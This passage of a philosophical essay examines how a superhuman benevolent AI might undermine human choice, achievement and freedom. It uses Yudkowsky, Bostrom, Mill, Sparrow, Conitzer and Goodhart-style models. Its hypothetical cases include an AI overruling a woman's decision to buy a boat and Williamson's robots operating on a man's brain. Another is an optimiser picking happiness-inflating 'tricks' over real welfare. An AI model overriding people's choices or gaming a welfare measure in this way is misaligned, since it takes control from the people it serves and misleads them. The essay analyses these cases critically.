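| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The first AI works like a state benefit that falls by a dollar for every dollar the claimant earns, so earning money makes Leila no richer until she passes a million. The second works like an unconditional basic income, so every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. Long before anyone worried about superhuman AI, people complained that benefits of the first kind made work pointless.

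The first AI pays in advance, which complicates the case. Once Leila has her $250, she will have only that if she stops working, so how much she ends up with still seems to depend on her. Yudkowsky appeals to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a very good predictor has already acted on its forecast of your choice. He thinks Leila should reason as if a decision to be idle would have brought her the larger gift. Philosophers disagree about that puzzle, but we can avoid it by changing the example. The AI could make a new forecast and a new gift every January. If Leila grew lazier over the years, the gifts would grow to match, and she would never be poorer for it. Or the AI could wait until December and make up whatever she had failed to earn, which requires no prediction.

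Yudkowsky raises an objection to his own view. If Leila minds being steered like this, what is good for her seems to depend on how the AI reasons. She would happily take $250 from an AI that had only $250 to give, but would object to the same sum from one that had calculated exactly what she needed. She would even have to object to the flat million if the AI gave it because it wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. This makes it hard to see how anyone could help her, because the giver must choose the right gift and also arrive at it in the right way. Yudkowsky replies that we don't care who cures cancer or how, but we do care how our own lives unfold, and a helper should respect this.

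One of his commenters had a better answer, based on what the AI would have done if Leila had worked more or less. An AI with only $250 would have given her $250 however hard she worked, while an AI aiming at exactly $1,999,750 would have given her more if she had earned less. We can describe this difference without mentioning the AIs' reasoning, and it isn't strange to care about it, just as it isn't strange to think that a locked door makes me unfree to leave a room even if I never try to open it.

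Another commenter argued that Leila still chooses between two very different lives, since she can become rich by working or live as a rich idler. The commenter added that someone who doesn't care how Leila got her money can hardly care so much how the AI decided on its gift. This seems right as far as money goes. Leila's work may also be interesting, teach her a great deal and bring her friends, and the AI's guarantee affects none of that. A guarantee also doesn't have to be as high as hers. If the AI had promised that she would never have less than $10,000, she would hardly have noticed, and people usually welcome help that keeps one mistake from ruining them.

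But the reply depends on the AI making up the difference only in her bank account. Suppose it does the same in the rest of her life. When Leila neglects her friends, it smooths things over with them. When she stops practising the piano, it finds her an audience with lower standards. She can still choose whether to make an effort, but her friendships, reputation and comfort will be much the same either way.

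### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky proposes that the stronger agent stop doing favours. Courts follow precedent, he explains, partly so that people can foresee the legal consequences of their actions and plan around them. Gravity is even more predictable. People know it makes no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build better aeroplanes instead of praying for it to spare them. A superhuman AI could therefore improve the rules of people's world, keep them stable and simple enough for people to use, and otherwise not interfere. One new rule might be that wounds never become infected. He can't think of a less harmful kind of help, though he doesn't claim that there isn't one.

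The proposal deals with both dangers. People could rely on the effects of their actions and wouldn't sit waiting for a rescuer who never intervenes. The proposal also has some everyday appeal. One commenter would much rather have fixed rules for unemployment benefit than an official deciding how much money would be good for him.

Fixed rules, however, are hard on people in trouble. A rule that makes no exception for Leila when she is lazy also makes none when she is in despair, and one commenter wanted somewhere easier to rest when life became too painful. The rules may also be less simple than they sound. Applying "no unwanted suffering" requires something to judge which suffering is unwanted, while a law of physics requires no such judgment. A commenter worried that we would end up in a world controlled by an alien mind after all. Yudkowsky replied that judges also think in complicated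 ways, but people can predict them because people think in similar ways. That is reassuring only if the AI's rules reflect concepts that people share.

A more fundamental reply is that a superhuman designer would foresee what Leila would do under each possible set of rules, so in choosing the rules it would seem to choose her life. One commenter said that he wanted "fundamental choices", not choices within a scheme that an AI had invented.

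The designer's reason for choosing those rules matters here. One designer might choose them because anybody could understand and use them, while knowing that under them Leila would become a vet and marry a baker. Another might choose the same rules after searching through billions of rulebooks for one with that result. If Leila had been the sort of person to turn the baker down, the first designer would have left the rules alone and she would have stayed single, but the second would have chosen a different rulebook. The second designer does all its meddling in advance, and Leila has no more say than if it had arranged her evenings one at a time.

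Leila could hardly tell from her own experience which designer she had. It would help if the designer had to set the same rules for everyone before any of the people concerned were born, because it is hard to arrange one particular marriage through laws of nature. A sufficiently capable designer might still manage it, so stable rules reduce the problem without removing it.

Foresight alone seems much less worrying. In *Book Review*, Alexander imagines a computer that can calculate from people's genes and training exactly how much they will be able to lift in a year or two. He doubts that weightlifting would still be much of a sport, and he may be right, because a contest with a known result is dull. But the result would still be up to the lifter. If the computer forecasts that a woman will lift 100 kilograms, the forecast takes into account the training she will do, and it would have been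 lower if she weren't going to train.

### What makes something an achievement

So far the complaint has been that help can make a person's choices ineffective. People also care about having done something difficult. Bradford (2016), summarizing her book in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an achievement is a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product needn't be valuable. Standing on top of Everest is worth nothing in itself, and someone who gets there by helicopter has hardly achieved anything. Difficulty is relative to the person, so tying a pair of shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Competence matters too, because struggling hard with no idea what you are doing isn't enough, even if things happen to turn out well. Some luck is allowed, as in the discovery of penicillin, provided the achiever can still take the credit.

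Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty can make something good, even though we usually try to avoid it. Perfectionism is the view that it is good for people to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Reason is the usual example, and Bradford adds the will. Doing something difficult exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason.

By this standard, general advice does little harm. If the earring tells a woman that she would be happiest as a violinist, she still has to practise for ten years, and the achievement is as much hers as if a teacher had suggested the violin. But if the earring moves her fingers, the skill is the earring's, and a flawless concerto is not her achievement.

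Bradford's account treats Leila quite differently from Yudkowsky's. Leila earned $999,750, and if the work was hard and she did it well, that was an achievement, whatever the AI would have done if she had been idle. Similarly, a woman who swims out and rescues a drowning child has saved him, even if a lifeguard would otherwise have done it. So someone can achieve a great deal even when her choices make little difference to how well off she is. Conversely, if an AI let Leila pick a life from a catalogue and supplied it the next morning, her choice would make an enormous difference, but she would have achieved nothing. A benefactor who wants people to have both achievements and choices that make a difference must let some results depend on those choices and leave people some of the work.

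That might suggest that a kind benefactor should make our lives harder. Bradford considers someone who washes all her clothes by hand. This is difficult, so it seems to count as an achievement, yet hardly anyone has reason to do it. Bradford replies that difficulty can attract us for its own sake, since people bake their own bread even when they could buy better bread. She adds that most of us have more valuable achievements to pursue than laundry, such as bringing up children or doing a job well. Her second point assumes that those achievements are still available. If a superhuman AI did everybody's job and was better at bringing up children, washing clothes by hand might become more appealing.

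### Purpose when nobody needs your help

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a relatively shallow problem, which a culture of leisure could solve. The deeper problem is that even self-improvement would be redundant. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their muscles overnight, or to study if an AI could edit new skills into their brains.

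In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom described purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. He compared the things people have to do, from paying the rent to brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Without them, people might turn into contented blobs. His main remedy is artificial purpose, which people already have when they play games. Golfers want to get a ball into eighteen holes using a golf club, so carrying it round by hand wouldn't achieve their goal. People in a solved world could likewise choose goals that limit how they can be reached, and tell the AI not to help.

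If Bradford is right, artificial purpose is enough for achievement. Climbing Everest is just as hard and takes just as much skill if a helicopter could have taken you up. But artificial purpose doesn't give you the sense that anyone needs you to climb. Alexander finds Bostrom's suggestions for creating that need a little gimmicky. For instance, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save. It is hard to imagine a climber taking much pride in saving someone that way.

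A better example, which The Independent also attributes to Bostrom, is making a gift by hand to express a feeling for someone you care about. Another might be remembering a hard-working grandmother because she wanted her descendants to do so. An AI could make a finer gift or recite the grandmother's life without a mistake, but it can't be her grandson remembering her. These purposes survive because somebody cares who does the thing, as the woman with the sudoku did, and nobody invented them to keep people busy. A superhuman AI would therefore leave people with at least some things to do for one another, though perhaps not enough to fill their time.

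The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which would be a problem for people whose efforts are redundant. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things around us. Hammerton finds this a plausible theory of meaning, but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals or explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against the immense pleasures of his utopia. Bostrom's suggestion also doesn't solve the problem of control. Someone who spends her days admiring a world that the AI runs may have a meaningful life, but she doesn't decide how it goes.

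Bostrom mentions in passing that there could be zones where the AI doesn't operate, for people who think a climb wouldn't count without a real risk of death. Alexander asks what should happen when a climber falls into a crevasse there and shouts that she has changed her mind. If the AI rescues her, the danger was never real, but if it doesn't, it lets someone die who is begging to live. But a climber needn't risk her life to be in charge of the climb. If the AI would pull her out of any crevasse and take her back to camp, she still has to climb to reach the summit. If it would carry her to the summit whenever she got tired, her efforts would make no difference to whether she got there.

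Whoever the benefactor is, the question is whether the person's own choices still affect how her life goes. They must affect things she cares about, because a prisoner who can choose between two kinds of soup isn't in charge of his life. She must also be able to foresee roughly what the effects will be. If every decision had large but random effects, her choices would matter a great deal, but she wouldn't be in charge of her life.

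Suppose the woman whose work, friendships and evenings the AI arranges resigns from her job one Monday and insults her closest friend. If she then has to look for work and apologise, her choices still count for something. They count for very little if, by Friday, the AI has found her an even better job and talked her friend into forgiving her. But an ordinary week, when she does what the AI expects, looks the same either way. She could find out which situation she is in only by doing something the AI hadn't planned for, and she may never want to if it understands her well enough.

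## Paternalism and dependence on another's goodwill

Ruth has driven a bus for thirty years and wants to spend her savings on a sailing boat. A superhuman AI tells her truthfully that she would be lonely at sea and would sell the boat at a loss within two years. It also says she would be much happier with an allotment and a place in the local choir. She understands the forecast and still wants the boat, so the AI stops her from buying it. A year later she has an allotment and sings in the choir, and she is as happy as the AI predicted.

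The AI didn't lie to Ruth. It didn't tamper with her desires either, since people often come to enjoy what they end up doing. One can still object that it overruled her for her own good, which is paternalism. One can also object that it could overrule her, about this or anything else, whenever it chose. Philosophers call that power domination, and this objection would apply even if the AI had let her buy the boat.

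### Who knows best

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may force competent adults to do anything merely for their own good. One of his reasons was that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than an outsider can, so outsiders who interfere will probably get things wrong.

Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, calls it bizarre to suppose that we are always the best judges of our own well-being. People will eat a lot of stale popcorn, for example, just because it is in front of them. Mill needed only the weaker claim that people usually judge better than those who would overrule them. That is plausible when a government ministry would overrule them, but in this case we have assumed it is false. Ruth knows better than anyone how loneliness feels to her now, but the AI is better at predicting how lonely she would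 be in the middle of the Atlantic. Mill also thought that nobody cares about a person's welfare as much as that person does, and a devoted AI could make that false too. His argument is still a good reason to doubt that any real system judges as well as this one, but if one did, the argument would not show that it was wrong to overrule Ruth.

Mill did allow people to stop a man who is about to cross a damaged bridge and check whether he knows about the damage. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism. On this view the AI may warn Ruth, and perhaps hold up the sale for a week, but must then let her buy the boat. But soft paternalists protect only voluntary choices. Begon explains in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that Joel Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice rule out coercion, ignorance, disturbed emotions, mistaken reasoning and haste, and that few decisions fully meet them all.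 An AI that understood Ruth well enough could find a flaw in any decision she made. Her love of boats might come partly from a film she saw when she was nine and partly from an argument with her supervisor. If every such flaw justified interference, soft paternalism would let the AI run her life.

### Whether it is an insult

Perhaps the wrong in paternalism doesn't depend on who judges better. In 2000 Seana Shiffrin argued that a paternalist puts her own judgement in place of someone else's because she thinks hers is superior, in a matter that is properly his to control. She need not force him to do anything. If she refuses to help him put up shelves because she thinks he ought to learn carpentry and won't do it without a push, she is being paternalistic. So is someone who hides a smoker's cigarettes without permission, even if the smoker has said he wants to quit. Shiffrin thinks such acts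 insult a competent adult by disrespecting his ability to direct his own life.

Jonathan Quong's 2011 account is narrower. For Quong, a paternalist tries to improve someone's welfare because she thinks poorly of that person's ability to do so himself, even when he has the relevant information. Quong thinks this is presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as if he couldn't form and pursue his own idea of a good life.

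Both accounts count the AI as paternalistic in the boat case, where it thinks Ruth is about to make a mistake. They can differ when the AI thinks that Ruth would choose quite well but that it could choose better. On Quong's account it may not be acting paternalistically then, because it has no low opinion of her. On Shiffrin's account it is, because it still puts its judgement in place of hers. The difference matters because a superhuman AI could improve on nearly all of Ruth's decisions, including the good ones. Shiffrin's account seems better here. If it is objectionable to take a decision away from someone who would have made it badly, it can hardly be less objectionable to take it from someone who would have made it well.

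But it may not be insulting to hear that you are worse at something than a superhuman AI, since people don't mind that a calculator is better at arithmetic. Begon reports a similar point from Peter de Marneffe, who observes that a speed limit also substitutes the government's judgement for the driver's, but need only imply that the driver makes the sort of mistakes everybody makes. Cornell thinks the insult lies in what an act expresses, which depends on its context. A husband has little to complain about if a wife who plainly respects him makes him eat a salad now and then, but plenty if everything she does expresses the view that he can't choose for himself, even if she never forces him to do anything. By this standard, Ruth could forgive the AI for one boat but not for arranging her whole life.

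*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) defends paternalistic laws by arguing that a state doesn't lower a citizen's moral status when it acts on a justified negative judgement about her abilities, and that general laws carry less stigma because they don't distinguish finely between people. This defence doesn't help the AI much. A helmet law applies to every motorcyclist, good or bad, but the AI blocked this boat because of what it knew about Ruth.

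Other philosophers think the paternalist does wrong by acting on her low opinion of someone's judgment. David Enoch argues that we wrong someone when we act on the belief that she will choose badly, even if the evidence supports it, because her autonomy gives us a reason to disregard that belief when we decide what to do. Merely holding the belief doesn't wrong her. Daniel Groll imagines a doctor who operates on an unconscious patient for fear that he will refuse once he wakes up. The doctor has done something wrong even if the patient would have agreed. Groll thinks a competent person's will should settle such questions, not just be given a great deal of weight. So his objection would still apply if the AI let Ruth have her boat on the grounds that losing it would upset her more than loneliness would, because the AI would be treating her decision as one more fact about what makes her happy.

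*Identity Threat* gives the example of Tina, who steers Ursula's choice of where to study because Tina is the better judge of such things. Ursula may admit that Tina would choose better, but she is unlikely to admit that this entitles Tina to choose for her. Even if Tina were a thousand times better at choosing universities, Ursula would have more reason to ask for her advice, but the choice would still be Ursula's because it is her education.

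In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) argues that we should defer to people's judgement about their own lives even when we know it is worse than ours. People can reason badly about their lives, so anyone who respects their ability to do it must respect a fallible ability. If I defer to you only when you are right, I am deferring to my own view of what is right. Cholbi compares this deference to a judge's duty to disregard hearsay, which may well be true. A consequentialist will reply that judges exclude hearsay because it often misleads, whereas the AI's forecasts don't. That is a fair objection to the comparison but not to the main argument, which doesn't depend on how often the forecasts are right.

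Cholbi thinks a great benefit can outweigh what is wrong with paternalism. He also thinks some forms are worse than others, depending on which of three abilities the paternalist takes over: roughly, seeing what is worth considering, choosing between the possibilities, and carrying out the choice. If Ruth had decided to lose weight, an AI that hid her biscuits would take over only the last of these. An AI could avoid ever having to refuse her a boat by keeping boats out of her sight for years, so that she never thought of buying one. But it would then be taking over the first ability, which Cholbi considers the most serious form of paternalism.

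### Mill's other argument

Mill also thought that choosing has value even when we choose badly. He held that we exercise judgement, perception and even moral preference only when we make choices, and that these abilities, like muscles, grow stronger with use. A benefactor could partly meet this point by giving Ruth plenty of other decisions to practise on. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* quotes Mill's further claim that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself.

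A hedonist will reject this claim, but it doesn't assume anything about who knows best. Its force depends on what the benefactor decides for her. De Marneffe argues that having to wear a seatbelt doesn't undermine anyone's status as an independent adult, and he seems right, because hardly anyone's way of life consists in not wearing one. But going to sea at sixty is a way of life, so Mill's argument gives the AI much more reason to let Ruth sail than to let her sail without a life jacket.

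### Children, and people who never catch up

Parents overrule small children many times a day, and Mill did not object to this. According to the encyclopedia's entry, he put the burden of proof on those who would interfere with an adult of sound mind, but when the person is a child, he put it on those who object to the interference. Parents' authority also has a natural end. They set a four-year-old's bedtime partly so that she will grow into someone who can decide for herself, and a mother who still sets it when her daughter is forty has failed in that aim.

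The gap in judgement between Ruth and the AI will never close, but we don't usually think that better judgement is enough to give someone authority over another adult. A chess grandmaster has no say in whom a weak player marries. If better judgement were enough, every adult would have the standing of a child for life once a superhuman AI arrived. Ian Carter, whom Cholbi quotes, argues that once people have a minimum ability as moral agents, respect requires us not to let differences above that minimum affect how we treat them. Ruth reached that minimum decades ago, and the arrival of a cleverer AI doesn't put her back below it.

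This reply works for boats, marriages and careers, which people have always managed for themselves, however imperfectly. It is weaker for choices that only a superhuman AI could make possible. Suppose such an AI offered to rebuild Ruth's memory in one of nine ways, and no human could understand the differences between them. She might be about as competent to choose as a four-year-old is to choose a mortgage. The AI might then have something like a parent's authority over that decision, though Ruth could still turn down all nine options. It would also have a parent's duty to leave her as able as possible to make the next decision.

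### Protection carried to the limit

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor called Sledge has seen a war fought with weapons that his discoveries made possible. He builds robots, the humanoids, that must serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They spread from planet to planet and reach the town where Underhill, a dealer in older and clumsier robots, lives with his family. They take over the cooking and driving because knives and cars are dangerous, and they fit doors that only a humanoid can open. Sledge tries to destroy the machinery that controls them and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, no longer believing that he invented them. Underhill tells them that he is happy too, so that they won't operate on him, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

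The humanoids are bad at making people happy until they resort to surgery, so even a hedonist can object to most of what they do. Sledge told them to obey people as well as guard them, but nearly anything a person does carries some risk, so in practice the duty to guard overrode the duty to obey. The same could happen with a gentler benefactor told to make people happy and respect their wishes, unless someone had settled which instruction took priority.

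The story also shows why the two objections are separate. Suppose the humanoids decided that paternalism was wrong and gave back the knives and the car keys. Underhill could cook and drive again, but he would still depend on their goodwill, because they could change their minds.

### The kind master

Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of the republican theory of freedom, would say that Underhill was still unfree. On this theory, a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and lets him do whatever he likes. Pettit holds that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them.

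Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses this theory to argue that even a friendly superhuman AI would make people its pets. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman AI could interfere in people's choices, and they couldn't stop it.
2. Such power is arbitrary unless something other than the AI's own will forces it to respect people's interests as they see them.
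3. The AI's friendliness is part of its own will, and people who couldn't stop it couldn't force it to do anything.
4. Anyone who lives under arbitrary power is unfree, even if its holder never uses it.
5. So people who lived with a friendly superhuman AI would be unfree.

Sparrow takes the first premise from the people who worry about making AI friendly, since they would worry less if they expected to be able to restrain it. He considers the suggestion that the AI might merely carry out what people decide after discussion, and replies that a government leaves its citizens free only if they can check it, ultimately by overthrowing it, when its reasons fail to convince them. He concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might produce such an AI, though he admits that there might be circumstances in which they should agree to become its pets.

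The third premise gives Sparrow the most trouble. He argues that even if someone could guarantee that the AI would never want to act against people's interests, it could still harm them if it wanted to, so they would still be subject to its whims. He thinks they would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want such a thing, and he wonders whether that AI would be a genuine agent. But a good nurse may be unable to bring herself to smother a patient, and nobody thinks less of her as an agent. By allowing that an inability to want to do harm would be enough, Sparrow allows that goodwill can make people free if it is firm enough. This raises the question of how firm it has to be.

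### How likely is interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's theory. They think a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to prevent her from doing various things. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to subdue his whole community but wants only to live alone in the hills. It seems odd to say that his neighbours lost their freedom when he was born. If the mere possibility of interference were enough to make someone unfree, nobody would ever be free, since any person's neighbours could overpower her if they all joined in.

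Suppose that the AI lets Ruth sail after all, and that there is one chance in a thousand each year that it will stop her from living as she pleases. The chance that it does so at least once in fifty years is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. Many people face much worse odds from their governments, employers or families. Carter and Kramer would say that those people are less free than Ruth, and Pettit can't easily say so, even though it seems true.

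Carter and Kramer can also explain much of what is wrong with kind masters. A slave whose master likes flattery can go to town or refuse to flatter him, but he can't do both. On their view, losing that combination of actions makes him less free, even though his master never says no. Pettit suggests an "eyeball test", on which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow predicts that people would fail it with a superhuman AI, because they would pander to it as dogs pander to their owners to get fed. If he is right, they would be less free on Carter and Kramer's view as well. But his prediction assumes that the AI's kindness depends on how people behave. Ruth has no reason to pander to an AI that would treat her just as well after she had cursed it every morning for a year.

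A tenant with a lease and a tenant whose landlord lets her stay because he is fond of her may be equally likely to keep their homes. But if the fond landlord fell out with his tenant, she could only hope that he made up with her, while the tenant with the lease could go to court. Kramer might call this a difference in status or security instead of freedom, but the label doesn't seem important. Most people would rather have the lease, though the more certain they were of the landlord, the less they would pay for it. This suggests that domination is a matter of degree and that Sparrow is wrong to treat all benevolent power as slavery.

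### Who could hold it to the lease?

A lease protects a tenant only if a court can enforce it. Pettit thinks laws and institutions can make power safe by letting people contest decisions, so one might hope they could also make a superhuman AI's power safe.

Weaker people do hold stronger ones to account. No citizen can defeat an army, but armies consist of people who may refuse to fire on their neighbours, and governments need taxpayers. Few patients know enough medicine to tell whether a surgeon blundered, so they rely on other surgeons, who understand the operation and have no reason to hide the mistake. In each case the powerful party either needs the people it has power over or has equals who will take their side, whereas a superhuman AI might not need anybody.

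The system might have equals, though. If several such systems belonged to different owners and watched one another, Ruth could turn to one for help against another. She would still depend on agents she couldn't control, but not on the goodwill of any single one. The arrangement would fail if the systems found it easier to agree with one another than to compete, and Ruth would probably be slow to find out.

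People could also try to control the AI by deciding what it can want before it outgrows them. Sparrow warns that this could lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests. How serious that risk is depends on how well people can say what they want.

### What the ants could ask for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants could somehow get humans to serve them. He assumes the humans do exactly what the ants arranged, so neither disobedience nor ill will is the problem. The humans describe how it went in seven short "memoirs".

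| What the humans may do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never learn about disease, and colonies collapse |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies |
| The usual tasks, with science in their spare time | They identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it |
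| Only pass on information | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Act on their science, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves ant hills and the ants' surroundings as they are | They fill other planets with laboratories for the ants' protection, while the ants stay on Earth |
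| Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council infers that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light |

The anteater farms are the most alarming result. People who worry about badly chosen goals for AI usually describe disasters that we could have foreseen, but the ants couldn't have foreseen the farms and wouldn't understand them afterwards. The council is funnier and just as troubling. Its members are conscientious, but Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what an ant would want if it understood physics, since an ant that understood it would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants. Much the same problem might arise for an AI that tried to work out what Ruth would want if she understood everything the AI understands.

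People are much better placed than ants, because they can ask questions, write laws and explain difficult things to one another over generations. Conitzer accepts that the analogy fails if superhuman AI is only somewhat beyond us, so that with effort and help we could still contribute usefully to its decisions. He doubts the gap would be that small, and suggests quantum physics may be a sign that human understanding is already near a limit. That is weak evidence, since physicists use the theory very successfully even if they can't picture it. But the ants' dilemma doesn't require such a large gap. The weaker side must either permit only what it understands and forgo the antifungal, or permit more and trust the stronger side's judgement about what the weaker side would want.

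### The contented dog

Sparrow expects readers to find it obvious that nobody should want to be a pet. Yet most people who own a contented dog see nothing wrong with its life. A few philosophers disagree. Gary Francione, for instance, thinks that people should stop breeding pets because pets depend on their owners for everything. Most critics of pet-keeping object to more specific problems, such as dogs being left alone all day or breeds that can hardly breathe. Those objections don't apply to a healthy dog that has company and exercise, although its owner still has almost complete power over it.

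This is awkward for Sparrow. A dog makes choices, and its owner can interfere with them at will, so on Pettit's definition the owner seems to dominate it. If domination is bad for anyone who suffers it, the contented dog is badly off. But if the dog is fine, one party's power over the other can't be all that is wrong with being a pet.

A republican can reply that freedom from domination is a good only for creatures that can ask for reasons and object to the answers. A dog may not want to go to the vet, but it has no view about whether its owner is entitled to take it there, and no plans for next year that depend on his permission. Ruth has such views and plans. This is a good reply, and it also explains why a permanent gap seems harmless in the dog's case, since the dog was never going to run its own life as Ruth already runs hers. So people wouldn't become like dogs merely because something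 else was as far above them as they are above dogs. They would have to lose their plans and their interest in being consulted, and a benefactor who caused this would have removed the objection by damaging the people who could make it.

The dog doesn't rely entirely on its owner's kindness. In many countries an owner who starves his dog breaks the law, and a neighbour can report him. The dog can't report him itself, but it has some protection because other people are as clever as its owner and some of them care about dogs. A pet whose owner had no neighbours would be much less secure, even if he was very fond of it.

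### Refusing, contesting and leaving

If domination comes in degrees, we can ask whether the recipient of any benefit could refuse it, contest it or leave without relying on the benefactor's kindness. Even if the most brilliant surgeon dislikes a patient, she can refuse the operation, complain to a medical board or find another surgeon. A small child can do little of this, but other adults can intervene for him, and in time he will be able to leave. Underhill can't refuse the humanoids or get away from them, and nobody he could complain to has any power over them.

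Refusing is much easier than contesting. Ruth would have to understand what the AI did to show that it has rebuilt her memory badly, but she can turn the offer down just by saying no, provided that something other than the AI's goodwill ensures her refusal is respected. But the right to refuse or leave is worth less the more a person would lose by using it. A patient who leaves a brilliant surgeon can usually find another who is nearly as good. If only the AI can cure Ruth's illness, she would have to give up the cure to leave, so her freedom to leave is much like the freedom of Conitzer's ants to do without the antifungal.

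## Why happiness says less about welfare when a clever agent aims at it

Suppose Ruth is free to leave the AI and is deciding whether to go. She will probably ask herself whether she is happy, and she is. That would usually be a good reason to stay. People who are lonely, ill or badly treated tend to be unhappy, so happiness is a fair sign that a life is going well. But an AI that searches a great many ways of arranging her life for the one that makes her happiest may pick one that does her little good.

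Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later and is too strong, since a pupil who revises for a test usually learns something. How much less useful a measure becomes depends on how it goes wrong, which a small model can show.

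### The simplest model

Let each way of arranging Ruth's life have a true welfare V and a visible happiness U, which is how happy she would seem to the AI. Then

U = V + E,

where E is an error, meaning anything that makes her seem happier or unhappier than her welfare warrants. Suppose that V and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A welfare of 0 is then a middling life for Ruth. The AI picks the option with the highest U.

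U is the sum of V and another part with the same distribution, so on average V will be half of U. U itself is the highest of many random draws. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The standard deviation of U is √2, so the highest of 1,000 values of U averages 1.414 × 3.24 ≈ 4.58.

| Options the AI considers | Happiness of the one it picks | Welfare of the one it picks | Welfare if it had picked by welfare |
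|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

A bigger search leaves Ruth better off, but it also widens the gap between how well she seems to be doing and how well she is doing, from 1.09 to 3.44. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on this kind of model, concludes that a measure with normal errors is "inefficient, but it's not doomed".

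*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same model to tests of AI systems. It concludes that only better measures help, not stronger optimisation, because the genuine share of the gain stays fixed while the wasted part grows without bound. Stronger optimisation doesn't raise that share, but Ruth is still better off with a welfare of 3.44 than 1.09, even if she seems to be doing better than that. Better measures do help a good deal. Halving the errors would make V four-fifths of U, and the best of 1,000 options would give her 2.90 instead of 2.29.

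In this model, choosing by happiness doesn't change how much welfare to expect at a given level of happiness. If Ruth had reached a happiness of 4.58 by luck, her expected welfare would still be 2.29. But choosing by happiness makes very high levels common, and the errors are largest at those levels. Anyone who knew the model could allow for this by halving the happiness figure.

Comparisons between people become less informative, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that when V and E are normal, the correlation between a measure and the goal falls towards zero as we look only at higher and higher scores. They call this the benign form of the law when the goal itself keeps rising. In Ruth's case, the correlation between happiness and welfare is 0.71 across all the options, but only about 0.2 among the roughly eleven in a million with a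 happiness above 6. So if the AI also arranged her neighbour's life and Ruth is slightly happier, we learn very little from that about which of them is better off.

### When large errors are less rare

Extreme values are very rare in a bell curve. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high total therefore most likely comes from V and E both being fairly high. Extreme values are less rare in distributions with heavier tails. If errors have a heavy tail and welfare doesn't, a very high total most likely comes from an enormous error, and V could be almost anything.

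Suppose that one arrangement in a thousand includes a trick, such as a drug that makes Ruth seem blissful whatever else is happening to her. Any trick makes her seem happier than every arrangement without one, and tricks differ so much in strength that the AI picks the strongest one available, regardless of the life that comes with it. Ruth then gets a random life, with an average welfare of 0. If the AI finds no trick, her expected welfare is 2.29, as in the simple model. With 1,000 options, the chance of finding no trick is 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368, so her expected welfare overall is 0.368 × 2.29 ≈ 0.84.

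The last column of the table shows the case where tricks also do harm, so a life with a trick has an average welfare of −2.

| Options the AI considers | Welfare without tricks | Welfare with harmless tricks | Welfare with harmful tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

When there are tricks, Ruth's welfare rises at first and then falls, while her happiness keeps climbing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of the third column in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If welfare V and error E are independent and E has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, choosing ever higher values of U eventually leaves welfare at the average it would have with no selection. If E instead has a light enough tail and welfare has no upper limit, welfare rises without limit.

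Nobody knows which case is closer to human happiness. Kwa and colleagues examined two programs that score an AI's answers on people's behalf, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is weak evidence about Ruth, because the programs have no moods to manipulate.

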